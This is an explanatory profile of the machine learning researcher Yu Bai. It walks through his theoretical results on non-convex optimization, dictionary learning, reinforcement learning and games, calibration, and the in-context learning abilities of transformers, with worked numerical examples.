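# Yu Bai: a research career from Stanford statistics to Salesforce Research and OpenAI

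## Who is Yu Bai, and what did the Stanford doctorate establish?

Yu Bai is a machine learning researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bai received a PhD in statistics from Stanford University in 2019, then worked at Salesforce Research, the software company's laboratory, before moving to OpenAI. Most of Bai's published work is in learning theory, the branch of statistics and computer science concerned with proving when and why learning algorithms succeed. This work first addressed optimization, then reinforcement learning (learning to act by trial and reward), and then transformers, the neural network design behind current language models, built mainly from layers of an operation called attention.

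The dates of Bai's later moves are approximate. The University of Minnesota's *CSE DSI Machine Learning Seminar with Yu Bai (Salesforce)* announced a talk for 30 January 2024 by Bai, then a Senior Research Scientist at Salesforce AI Research. By August 2025, a Yu Bai was listed as a contributor in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's technical description of two language models that anyone can download. The name alone is weak evidence that this is the same person. The computer science bibliography dblp lists this researcher as *Yu Bai 0017* and distinguishes nineteen other people with the same name. Mila's *Yu Bai (柏宇)* describes a doctoral student from Beijing who also studies in-context learning (how a model picks up a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights). Better evidence comes from John Duchi, who supervised Bai's Stanford doctorate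 and, in *Students and Postdoctoral Researchers*, gives Bai's current position as researcher at OpenAI.

### What there is to prove

Suppose a model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ, and suppose a loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on one example z. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n examples at hand:

R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ).

The population risk R(θ) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Computing R would take every example the source could ever produce, so people minimize R̂ instead and hope that R falls too. Much of learning theory is about how many examples justify that hope. The answer is called a sample complexity, which is the amount of data (or, in reinforcement learning, of play) that an algorithm needs to reach a stated accuracy.

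Even with enough data, one still has to find the θ that minimizes R̂. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes the slope of R̂ at the current θ, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. If the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a bowl, this works from any starting point. A non-convex loss can have several valleys, and gradient descent may end in one where R̂ is well above its minimum.

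The classical advice was therefore to choose convex losses, but deep learning did very well using simple gradient methods on highly non-convex ones. Bai's 2019 thesis, *When do gradient methods work well in non-convex learning problems?*, examines this mismatch through landscape analysis. This approach studies the risk as a surface over θ, identifying where it is flat and how it curves there, before considering how an algorithm would behave on it. Emmanuel Candès and Andrea Montanari joined Duchi on the thesis committee.

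### Smooth losses

The first part of the thesis draws on work with Montanari and Song Mei, then at Stanford's Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering. This began a long collaboration with Mei, who co-authored fourteen of the 39 conference papers that dblp lists for Bai up to 2024. OpenAI's model card lists both as contributors.

In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) started from a gap in the existing theory. Statisticians already knew that with enough data R̂ is close to R at every θ at once, but this bounds only the difference in height between the two surfaces, not the difference in slope. For example, adding the ripple ε sin(θ/ε²) to the bowl θ² with ε = 0.01 changes the height by at most 0.01, but the ripple's slope reaches 100. The resulting surface has many small valleys where gradient descent can stop.

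What one needs is closeness of the derivatives. The gradient ∇R collects the slopes in all p directions, and the Hessian ∇²R is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The central theorem of Mei and colleagues covers all θ in a ball of fixed radius. Once n is at least a constant times p log p, then with high probability

‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ τ √(C p log n / n) for every θ in the ball at once,

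and the two Hessians differ by at most τ² times the same square root. Here τ measures the noise in a single example and C is a constant that depends on the problem and on how much certainty one asks for.

The theorem has three assumptions. The gradient from a single example must vary around its mean with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The curvature from a single example may have somewhat heavier, exponential-type tails. The Hessian must vary smoothly with θ, at an average rate that may grow polynomially with p. This last condition excludes the loss that counts mistakes, which jumps between 0 and 1 and has no gradient at the jump, but a smooth approximation can be used instead.

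With p = 100 and the constants ignored, the gap is √(100 × 9.21 / 10,000), or about 0.30, for n = 10,000 samples. For n = 1,000,000 it is about 0.04, so a hundred times more data shrinks the gap by a factor of about eight. Whether 0.30 is small enough depends on how steep the population risk is, which the second theorem addresses.

A point is stationary if the surface is flat there, as at the bottom of a valley, at a peak, or at a saddle (a point from which the surface rises in some directions and falls in others). Mei and colleagues call R strongly Morse if its slope exceeds ε on the edge of the ball and, wherever its slope is at most ε, its curvature is at least η, upward or downward, along each of the Hessian's principal directions. If R is strongly Morse and there is enough data to bring the gradient gap below ε/2, then R̂ still has some slope wherever R is steeper than ε, so it has no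 stationary points there. In the nearly flat places that remain, the Hessians are close too, and each stationary point of R matches exactly one in R̂, of the same kind and within (2τ/η) √(C p log n / n) of it. If R has a single valley, so does R̂.

The catch is that somebody has to work out the shape of R, with pencil and paper, for each new problem. The paper does this for three:

- **Non-convex binary classification.** The model passes a weighted sum of d features through an S-shaped function σ and pays the squared error (y − σ(θ·x))² on a label y of 0 or 1. With n of order d log d, the empirical risk has one local minimum. Gradient descent closes in on it exponentially fast from anywhere in a large ball around the true θ, and the number of steps does not grow with d or n.
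- **Robust regression.** Here the model predicts a number, and the loss levels off for large errors, so that a few wild data points cannot drag the fit away. Under conditions on the noise, chiefly that it is symmetric, the conclusions are the same.
- **Mixtures of two Gaussians.** The data come in equal shares from two round clusters, and the task is to find the centres. Swapping the names of the clusters changes nothing, so there are two equally good valleys. The empirical risk has exactly these two in a ball around the saddle between them, and a trust region method (a descent method that also uses curvature) reaches one of them.

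These sample sizes are close to the best possible. For classification, no method can recover d parameters from fewer than d yes-or-no labels, and the theorem requires more than that only by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Mei and colleagues also treat the case of more parameters than samples, when only s of the true parameters are nonzero. Penalizing the sum of the parameters' absolute values then gives a unique minimum for n of order s log² d, at least for classification and regression. They left open whether a fast algorithm provably finds it.

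The simulations agree with these results fairly well. For classification, they generated 100 data sets for each combination of n and d, ran gradient descent on each from ten random starts, and counted a success when all ten runs ended at nearly the same point. The success rate rose quickly from 0 to 1 as n passed roughly d log d. They did not know whether there is a sharp threshold. On a real set of 690 Australian credit records, runs from different starts also converged to one another exponentially fast, as expected if there is only one local minimum.

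### A loss with kinks

All of this requires a twice-differentiable loss, but the second part of the thesis addresses a problem whose natural loss is not differentiable everywhere.

*Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries* (Bai, Jiang and Sun, 2018) studies orthogonal dictionary learning. A dictionary is a set of basic patterns, such as edges at various angles, and each data item combines only a few of them. Each data item y equals Ax, where the d columns of A are the patterns and x gives the amount of each pattern. The columns have length one and are at right angles to one another. Each entry of x is zero with probability 1 − ρ and Gaussian otherwise. The goal is to recover A from many observed y's.

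Bai and colleagues look for one column at a time, by minimizing

f(q) = (1/n) Σ |q·yᵢ| over vectors q of length one.

If q is a column of A, then q·y picks out a single entry of x, which is usually zero, so the average is small. The sum of absolute values is convex, but q has to stay on a sphere, which is not convex, so the problem is non-convex. The population version is again benign, in that its only minima are the d columns and their negatives, and every other stationary point is a saddle.

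The difficulty is in passing from the population to the data. The standard proof covers the sphere with a fine grid, checks that the empirical and population slopes agree at each grid point, and then fills the gaps by arguing that slopes hardly change between neighbouring points. That last step fails for an absolute value, because the slope of |t| jumps from −1 to +1 across zero, however close together the two points are. At zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a valid subgradient, so the proof has to compare random sets of slopes that can jump between neighbouring points.

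The repair has two parts. To compare sets, Bai and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. For the sets in question, a small Hausdorff distance means that the slopes agree in every direction, as the landscape argument requires. To deal with the jumps, they redefine closeness, counting two vectors p and q as neighbours if p·x and q·x rarely have different signs for a random sparse x. Such neighbours lie on the same side of almost every kink, so the slopes change little between them.

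The last step is to count the grid points under the new distance, because the proof needs more data when there are more of them. A direct count, which tracks the angle in every pair of coordinates, is exponential in d². Sorting the coordinates first and tracking only consecutive pairs reduces the exponent to about d log d. As a result, about d/t² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the slopes within t of their population values everywhere. The slopes that must be preserved can be as small as ρ/d^(3/2), and setting t to that size gives a sample size of about d⁴/ρ², again up to logarithmic factors.

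The final theorem requires about d^4 samples, up to logarithms. The algorithm, subgradient descent, repeatedly steps against any subgradient and rescales q to length one. A random start lands in a good region around one of the columns with probability at least one half, and descent then finds that column. Repeating the procedure about d log d times finds all the columns. A 2015 analysis by Sun and different co-authors had smoothed the kink away and needed d^5.5 samples. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirement falls from a hundred billion samples to a hundred million.

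A hundred million samples is still far more than the method needed in simulations, where it succeeded with about d² samples for d between 30 and 100, or about ten thousand at d = 100. Bai and colleagues note that their bounds on the slopes look tight near the edges of the good regions, so closing the gap would probably require analyzing the particular algorithm or also using curvature. They also found what looked like spurious local minima near the population saddles. The kinked loss therefore lacks the full matching of stationary points that smooth losses have, and the guarantee covers only the good regions.

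The test on photographs is less convincing. Bai and colleagues cut two images into 8 × 8 blocks, learned a dictionary for each image, and measured how sparse the resulting coefficients were on a scale from 1 (a single non-zero entry) to 8 (all entries equal in size). They took the scores, 5.9 and 6.4, as a sign of reasonable sparsity. But a vector of 64 independent Gaussian numbers, which is not sparse at all, also scores about 6.4, so the second image's score is not evidence of sparsity.

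### What this leaves unexplained about deep networks

Deep learning motivated the thesis, but the theorems do not cover it, first because large networks have too many parameters relative to their training data. With a million parameters and a million samples, the rate for smooth losses gives a gap of about 3.7, which is too large to guarantee anything, and large networks often have more parameters than training examples. The sparse version helps only when most of the true parameters are zero.

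Flatness is a deeper problem. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The minima therefore form continuous curves along which the risk is constant, so the strongly Morse condition fails at every minimum.

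Bai and colleagues described dictionary learning as an "(extremely!) primitive" deep network. They noted that the theory of training was only partial even for ReLU networks with two unknown layers of weights, and that most of the results they knew of covered only one unknown layer. Bai soon turned to neural networks directly, and dblp lists an October 2019 paper with Jason D. Lee on approximations of wide networks that go beyond the linear one. Bai's first paper on reinforcement learning had appeared that May.

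## What did Bai prove about reinforcement learning and games at Salesforce Research?

*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019), written while Bai was still at Stanford, studies how rarely a reinforcement learning algorithm can change its behaviour and still learn well. Changes are often difficult in practice. A hospital may need fresh approval from medical experts for each new treatment rule, and a video service with millions of users cannot retune its recommendations after every click.

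The setting is a Markov decision process in which an agent plays K episodes of H steps each. At each step, the agent observes one of S states, picks one of A actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the action at each step and state. Regret is the total reward the agent loses over all K episodes compared with the best policy.

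Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for each step, state and action, the reward from there to the end of the episode. After each visit, the algorithm moves the corresponding estimate towards the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the next state. In 2018 Chi Jin and co-authors had proved that Q-learning's regret grows only like the square root of the number of steps if rarely tried actions get a bonus, but their version may change its policy after every episode.

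Bai and colleagues instead keep two tables. They update the first after every observation and use the second to choose actions. Early on, the algorithm copies from the first table to the second at every visit to a given state and action. Later, it copies only when the number of visits has grown by a fraction 1/(2H(H + 1)) since the last copy. With H = 10, it copies at each of the first thousand or so visits, and after that whenever the count grows by about 0.45%, so a million visits lead to about 2,500 copies.

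The regret bound is the same as for the original algorithm, and the number of policy changes is at most of order H³SA log(K/A). Each step and state where the chosen action changes counts as one change. Any algorithm that makes fewer than HSA/2 changes will lose at least a quarter of the maximum conceivable reward on some problem. The upper and lower bounds on policy changes differ by a factor of about H² log K.

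The sharper of the paper's two regret bounds holds only after about H⁶S²A² steps. This burn-in is a trillion steps for H = 10, S = 100 and A = 10. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the first algorithm that combines near-optimal regret and logarithmically many switches with a burn-in that grows only linearly in S and A.

### Learning by self-play

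At Salesforce, Bai moved from single-player to two-player reinforcement learning, working with Chi Jin, who was by then at Princeton University. Programs for Go and StarCraft had become very strong through self-play, in which an algorithm learns by playing against itself. The existing proofs that self-play needs only a reasonable number of games relied on assumptions that removed most of the difficulty of exploring.

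A Markov game has several steps, and the players' joint actions at each step determine the rewards and the next state. In the two-player zero-sum version, both players see the state and act at the same time, one choosing among A actions and the other among B. The first player tries to maximize the total reward and the second tries to minimize it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, the gains the two players could still make this way add up to at most ε. The policies usually have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

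Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, started from optimism, a standard principle for a single agent. The agent acts on deliberately high estimates, so it soon tries any action it overrates and corrects the estimate. With two opposed players, the algorithm VI-ULCB keeps a high estimate for the first player and a low one for the second. Each player's best choice depends on the other's, so at every state the algorithm has to find an equilibrium of a small game in which the two payoffs no longer sum to zero. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. A second algorithm, VI-explore, separates exploring from exploiting and always runs in polynomial time, but needs somewhat more play.

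Both needed a number of episodes proportional to S²AB, while Bai and Jin proved only that about S(A + B) episodes are necessary. They left the gap as an open question. Four months later, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) closed the gap except for powers of H. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Episodes needed | Running time |
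|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB (Bai and Jin) | H⁴S²AB/ε² | no fast method known |
| VI-explore (Bai and Jin) | H⁵S²AB/ε² | polynomial |
| Nash Q-learning (Bai and colleagues) | H⁵SAB/ε² | polynomial |
| Nash V-learning (Bai and colleagues) | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | polynomial |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H³S(A + B)/ε² | – |

Nash Q-learning stores an estimate for every pair of actions at every state. With 10 actions each, that makes 100 pairs per state, and the algorithm has to see each pair often enough to average out the noise. Nash V-learning removes the opponent's action from the table. The first player does the following, and the second does the same with the signs reversed:

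1. For each step and state, store one value V, an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come, and a running loss for each of the player's own A actions.
2. Draw an action at random, favouring those with a low running loss.
3. Observe the reward and the next state, and compute how far the reward plus the next state's V falls short of the maximum, H.
4. Divide this shortfall by roughly the probability of having drawn that action, and use the result to update the action's running loss. The division makes up for all the visits at which the player drew something else.
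5. Move V towards the reward plus the next state's V, plus a bonus for uncertainty.

The opponent's choice still affects the reward and the next state, but the player treats it as one more reason why the same action gives different results on different visits. Steps 2 to 4 are a standard method for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of A slot machines. Even if an adversary sets the payoffs, the player's average loss after t visits is at most about √(A/t) above that of the best single action, however many actions the adversary has. Getting the excess below ε therefore takes about A/ε² visits for one player and B/ε² for the other. When neither player in a zero-sum game could have done much better by sticking to one action, their average play is close to an equilibrium. With 10 actions each, the bound scales with 10 + 10 = 20 per state instead of 10 × 10 = 100.

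The bound for V-learning has an extra factor of H, the number of steps in the game, which can cancel that saving. With 10 actions per player, (10 + 10)H is smaller than 10 × 10 only in games of fewer than five steps. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later removed the extra factor.

A more practical drawback is that both algorithms' guarantees apply to a nested mixture of past policies, not to the policies from the last episode. To play the mixture, a player picks a past episode at random, plays the first step as in that episode, and at each later step switches to the policy from a randomly chosen earlier visit to the current state. This requires storing every policy from training, so memory grows in proportion to the number of episodes. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the memory problem. *Fast Last-Iterate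 Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies when the latest policies approach an equilibrium, which would make the mixture unnecessary. Its authors used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help with the calculations in the proofs and to check them.

Bai and colleagues also proved that learning the best reply to one fixed opponent can be harder than learning an equilibrium. If the opponent's moves may depend on the whole history of the episode, finding a good reply is computationally as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem whose difficulty cryptographers rely on, even with only two states and two actions per player. If that problem is hard, the result rules out the most obvious design, pairing two fast learners that each do well over the whole game against any opponent. V-learning requires less because it applies the bandit guarantee separately at each state.

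### Many players, and the price of learning fast

Ten players with 10 actions each have 10 billion joint actions, and this number grows exponentially with the number of players. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium must also grow exponentially in the worst case, even in games with a single step and two actions per player. Song, Mei and Bai (2021) therefore asked, in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, what a large group of players could learn instead.

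One alternative to a Nash equilibrium, where players randomize independently, is a correlated equilibrium. Here the players may share a random signal that recommends an action to each of them, much as a traffic light does for drivers, and no player gains by switching to another action after seeing the recommendation. A *coarse* correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal.

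A coarse correlated equilibrium can include an action that is always worse than another. Suppose a player earns 1 for matching someone else's choice of left or right and 0 otherwise, and also has a third action that always pays 0.1 less than left. The other person does not care about the outcome and goes each way half the time. A signal that recommends the third action when the other person goes left, and right when they go right, earns the player 0.95 on average, while ignoring it earns at most 0.5. Following the signal is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the player takes the third action half the time. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to take the third action would do better by switching to left.

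Song and colleagues proved that players can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in about H⁵S·max Aᵢ/ε² episodes, where Aᵢ is player i's number of actions. Each player runs V-learning on their own actions, so the bound depends only on the size of the largest single action set. A correlated equilibrium takes about H⁶S·max Aᵢ²/ε² episodes, because each player runs a separate bandit learner for each action they might want to swap. For ten players with 10 actions each, the action factors in these bounds are 10 and 100. The bound for the best earlier algorithm, which Bai also co-authored, scaled with the number of joint actions, which is 10 billion in this example.

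The players have to accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. They also need common random numbers when they use the result, because they must all jump to the same past episode. The guarantee does not cover players who cannot coordinate this way.

Markov potential games avoid the trade-off. In these games, when one player changes policy, that player's expected reward changes by the same amount as a single function shared by all players. Games in which all players receive the same reward are an example. Song and colleagues let the players improve one at a time. Each accepted change raises the shared function, which is bounded, so the process must stop at an approximate Nash equilibrium. The number of episodes grows with the sum of the Aᵢ and with 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε⁶ for earlier methods.

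Two other groups also eliminated the exponential growth at about the same time. Weichao Mao and Tamer Başar did so for coarse correlated equilibria, and Jin and colleagues did so for both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. For correlated equilibria, Jin and colleagues needed a factor of H fewer episodes than Bai's group. They also showed that V-learning works with any bandit method that has a suitable guarantee, but they did not study potential games.

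### Games with hidden cards

These results all assume that the players see the full state, which excludes poker. A poker player cannot tell apart positions that differ only in the opponent's cards, and game theorists call such a group of positions an information set. Let X and Y be the two players' numbers of information sets. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of episodes needed for an approximate Nash equilibrium from about (X²A + Y²B)/ε² to about (XA + YB)/ε². With a million information sets and three actions per player, the numerator falls from six trillion to six million. They also proved a matching lower bound, up to logarithms and powers of H.

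The improvement comes from exploring the game tree more evenly. Suppose one action leads to a single later situation and another leads to 99. A player who chooses between them with equal probability spends half of the practice on one situation. Bai and colleagues weight each action by the number of information sets it can lead to at a given later step, so these two actions get weights of 1% and 99%. Each step has its own set of weights. They built this weighting into two standard methods. Mirror descent lowers the estimated losses while staying close to the previous policy. Counterfactual regret minimization runs a small learner at every information set and is widely used for games such as poker.

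The player has to know in advance which situations can follow which, but not the probabilities or rewards. One pass through the game tree is enough to learn this. Bai and colleagues left testing both methods to future work.

### How useful are the bounds?

Most of these algorithms keep a table with an entry for each state or information set. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so a bound proportional to the number of states, S, is useless for it. The bounds are large even for small games. With 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions per player and ε = 0.1, the bound for Nash V-learning is 200 billion episodes before constants and logarithms, and the corresponding lower bound is 200 million. By comparison, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from tens of millions of games.

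Such bounds have to hold for the hardest game that fits the definitions, and real games have structure that a table doesn't capture. It is hard to judge how much better the algorithms would do on an ordinary game, because these papers contain proofs but no experiments. Bai's earlier work on dictionary learning included simulations, which showed how loose the theorem was.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023), which Bai co-authored, moves partly beyond tables by extending decentralized learning with many players to function approximation. In this approach, a formula with adjustable parameters estimates the values of all states, so experience in one state can improve the estimates for others.

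### Why a correct model can be too sure of itself

Bai also worked on uncertainty at Salesforce, often with Huan Wang, a colleague who had joined Bai and Jin on a paper about games in which one player commits to a policy first. The best example is *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021), a paper on calibration by Bai, Mei, Wang and Caiming Xiong. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%, 90% turn out positive. Deep networks are often overconfident. One image classifier had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. The usual explanation is that such networks have enough parameters to memorize their training data.

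Bai and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in logistic regression, even when the labels really do come from the model and there are many more samples than features. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a positive label as σ(w·x), where x is a list of d features, w is a list of d weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the number of samples n grows in proportion to d and d/n is small, then at every confidence level p above one half, the true frequency of positive labels is lower than p by about C·d/n, where C is positive and depends on p and the length of the true weight vector w*.

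The reason lies in the fitted weights ŵ. Small errors in d directions add up, making ŵ longer than w* and turning it away by some angle θ. For Gaussian features, the true frequency among cases with forecast p is the average of

σ( (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ · ‖w*‖ · Z )

over a standard Gaussian variable Z. The factor in front of σ⁻¹(p) is less than one, which pulls the frequency back towards one half. Averaging over Z lowers it further, because σ flattens out above zero. With 100 features, 2,000 samples and w* of length one, the formula gives a true frequency of roughly 84% for forecasts of 90%. With 10,000 samples it is about 89%.

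This does not show up in classical statistics because d stays fixed while n grows. Random errors of order 1/√n, equally likely in either direction, hide the bias. When d grows with n, the bias remains after the random errors average out.

In simulations with d = 100 and d/n between 0.01 and 0.25, the fitted models were always over-confident, and the measured curves almost exactly matched the predicted ones. Bai and colleagues also tested logistic regression on 25,000 real photographs with 3,072 features each, divided into five classes. These data violate the Gaussian assumption, but the model was again over-confident, both on the true labels and on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model.

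Replacing σ with a curve that first bends upwards above zero produced slight under-confidence instead of over-confidence, but only for forecasts between about 50% and 51%. The theorem covers only models fitted without regularization, the common practice of penalizing large weights. A penalty that shortens ŵ without turning it much further from w* reduces the error, but the penalty that gives the best calibration may not give the best accuracy. Because the theorem is about a linear model, it does not show how much of a deep network's over-confidence has the same cause.

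## How did Bai's research move from reinforcement learning to transformers?

Bai's research moved gradually from reinforcement learning to transformers. CSAuthors, a site that compiles publication lists for computer scientists, lists 22 conference papers by Bai from 2020 to 2022, 12 of them about reinforcement learning or games. Bai's first two papers on how transformers work came out in 2023, along with six on reinforcement learning and games. Of the four conference papers from 2024, two are about reinforcement learning, one is about transformers and one is about both.

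Some of Bai's earlier work was close to the new subject. In-context learning is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so it can learn a new one quickly. In 2021, Bai co-wrote a paper on how much it matters in meta-learning to split each task's data into training and validation sets.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022) had meanwhile turned in-context learning into a problem that statisticians could analyse. They trained transformers from scratch on sequences of numerical examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new input x. Each sequence came from a different linear function, so the networks could not succeed by memorizing any one function. The trained networks predicted the new y about as accurately as least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function.

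Bai, Chen and colleagues thought such simple procedures were only a small part of what transformers can do. In *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), they set out to prove which statistical methods a transformer with fixed weights can carry out, and whether it can choose between them.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ that keeps the weights small, which helps when the data are noisy. It picks the w that minimizes

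(1/2N) Σ (w·xⱼ − yⱼ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Gradient descent with step size η starts from w = 0 and repeats

w ← w − η [ (1/N) Σ (w·xⱼ − yⱼ) xⱼ + λw ].

A transformer represents each example as a vector called a token. Here token hⱼ contains xⱼ, yⱼ and some space for the current w. An attention layer has several heads, and each head adds to token hᵢ the sum

(1/N) Σ σ(Qhᵢ · Khⱼ) Vhⱼ,

where Q, K and V are matrices of weights and σ is the ReLU function. Standard transformers use softmax instead, which makes the attention weights positive and forces them to sum to one. Bai and colleagues chose the ReLU for mathematical convenience.

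Both formulas are sums over the examples, so one attention layer can do one step of gradient descent:

1. Choose Q and K so that the product Qhᵢ · Khⱼ equals the prediction error w·xⱼ − yⱼ.
2. Add a second head with the sign reversed, because the ReLU discards negative errors. The difference between the two heads' outputs gives back the full error.
3. Choose V so that the heads multiply the error by −ηxⱼ and write the result into the space for w.
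4. Use a third head to subtract ηλw.

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with no penalty and η = 0.2, successive layers produce w = 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. A final layer multiplies w by the new input.

Running L steps takes L + 1 layers. Each layer's small errors at worst add up if the loss is convex, but they can grow exponentially if it is not. Solving ridge regression to within an error ε takes about 2κ log(C/ε) layers, where κ is the ratio between the loss's largest and smallest curvature, and C depends on the size of the inputs and weights. With 20 features, 40 examples and λ = 0.005, κ is around 30, so an error of 0.1 takes more than 200 layers. The networks in the paper's experiments had 12, so this guarantee does not cover them.

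Other methods need small changes. Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. After each gradient step, the feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero, stopping if it reaches zero. In logistic regression, the slope of the loss is a curved function of the prediction instead of a straight line. Several attention heads can approximate the curve with straight pieces, but the number of heads needed grows like 1/ε², where ε is the approximation error.

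### Choosing a method to suit the data

The best ridge penalty λ depends on the noise. If the d true weights are random with variance 1/d and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best penalty is λ = dσ²/N. With 20 features and 40 examples, the best λ is 0.005 for σ = 0.1 and 0.125 for σ = 0.5. The table shows the approximate mean squared error on a new example, calculated with the standard high-dimensional formula for ridge regression.

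| | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

A network that always applies the same penalty will do badly on one kind of data. Bai and colleagues constructed a transformer that picks the penalty separately for each sequence, although nothing in the input states the noise level. They call the mechanism post-ICL validation, ICL being short for in-context learning:

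1. Set some of the examples aside.
2. Fit a ridge regression with each penalty to the rest, using separate heads.
3. Measure each fit's error on the held-out examples.
4. Predict with the best fit, or with a blend if several are nearly tied.

Suppose there is one feature, one training example and one held-out example, both with x = 1. The ridge estimate is then y/(1 + λ), where y is the training label, and the formula gives penalties λ of 0.01 and 1 for noise levels of 0.1 and 1. In a low-noise sequence, the training label might be 1.0 and the held-out label 1.1. The estimates are then 0.99 and 0.50, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.36 on the held-out label, so the lighter penalty predicts better. In a noisy sequence with labels of 2.0 and 0.6, the estimates are 1.98 and 1.00, with squared errors of 1.90 and 0.16, so the heavier penalty predicts better.

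A single held-out example can easily mislead, and the guarantee is useful only for long sequences. With K noise levels, the expected loss (half the squared error) exceeds the best possible by an amount of order (log K/N)^(1/3). For two noise levels and 40 examples, this is 0.26 before constants, whereas choosing the right penalty in the table lowers the loss by only 0.02 to 0.03.

In the other mechanism, pre-ICL testing, the network examines the data before it fits anything. In the paper's example, it chooses between regression and classification. One attention layer with six heads checks whether every label is 0 or 1. If so, the network's output approximates logistic regression; otherwise, it approximates least squares.

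To test whether trained networks adapt in this way, Bai and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network on a mix of sequences with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. At each level, its error was close to that of ridge regression with the best penalty for that level, which no single fixed penalty could achieve at both. Networks trained on only one noise level were nearly optimal at that level and worse at the other. Another network, trained on both regression and classification, matched least squares on the regression task and logistic regression on the classification task.

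So the trained networks adapt to the data, but they may not do it by holding out examples. The best possible predictor for mixed noise levels is a weighted mixture of the two ridge fits, with weights that depend on the data. A network that approximated this mixture directly would have nearly the same errors.

### Learning to act from examples

The same approach extends to reinforcement learning if the input is a record of states, actions and rewards. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) studied transformers trained on such records from many environments to act in a new one without changing their weights. At each point in a record, the network learns to predict an expert's action. In one version, the expert is the algorithm that produced the record. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead trained the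 network to predict the best action in each environment.

Lin and colleagues proved that transformers can approximate three well-known algorithms:

- **LinUCB** is for bandits in which the expected reward is a linear function of an action's features. It fits a ridge regression to past rewards, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the action with the highest total.
- **Thompson sampling** picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.
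- **UCB-VI** applies the bonus idea to Markov decision processes with a table of states.

The transformer construction for LinUCB builds on the one for ridge regression, but uses accelerated gradient descent, which needs fewer layers, about √T for T rounds of play. The construction for UCB-VI needs 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps, with on the order of HS²A heads per layer for S states and A actions. For 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, that is 28 layers with roughly a million heads each.

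How well the trained network imitates the expert is a separate question. With n training records and rewards of at most 1, the difference in total reward over T rounds is at most of order

T² √R ( √(log(𝒩T/δ)/n) + √ε ).

Here 𝒩 measures how many noticeably different networks the chosen size allows, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and ε is the gap between the expert and the network that best imitates it. R measures how much the records differ from those the expert's play would produce. R equals 1 if the expert produced the records, but it grows exponentially with T in the worst case.

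If the labels are the best actions, the network learns to imitate Thompson sampling rather than the all-knowing expert. A short history can fit many environments, and the best action differs between them. The most accurate prediction therefore gives each action the probability that it is the best one given the history, and Thompson sampling chooses actions with those same probabilities.

In the main experiment, an eight-layer network was trained on 100,000 records of LinUCB playing 200 rounds with ten actions. In new environments, it came close to LinUCB's regret and did better than Thompson sampling. The theory would require about 10¹⁸ records, ignoring constants and logarithms, to bring the imitation error down to the level of LinUCB's regret.

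The mismatch R also affected performance in practice. In a bandit problem with five actions, a network trained with the best action as the label closely matched Thompson sampling when half its training records came from Thompson sampling and half from random play. When all the records came from random play, it matched Thompson sampling only for about the first 30 of 200 rounds.

### Does training find these weights?

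A construction proves that suitable weights exist. It does not show that training finds them, or that language models work this way.

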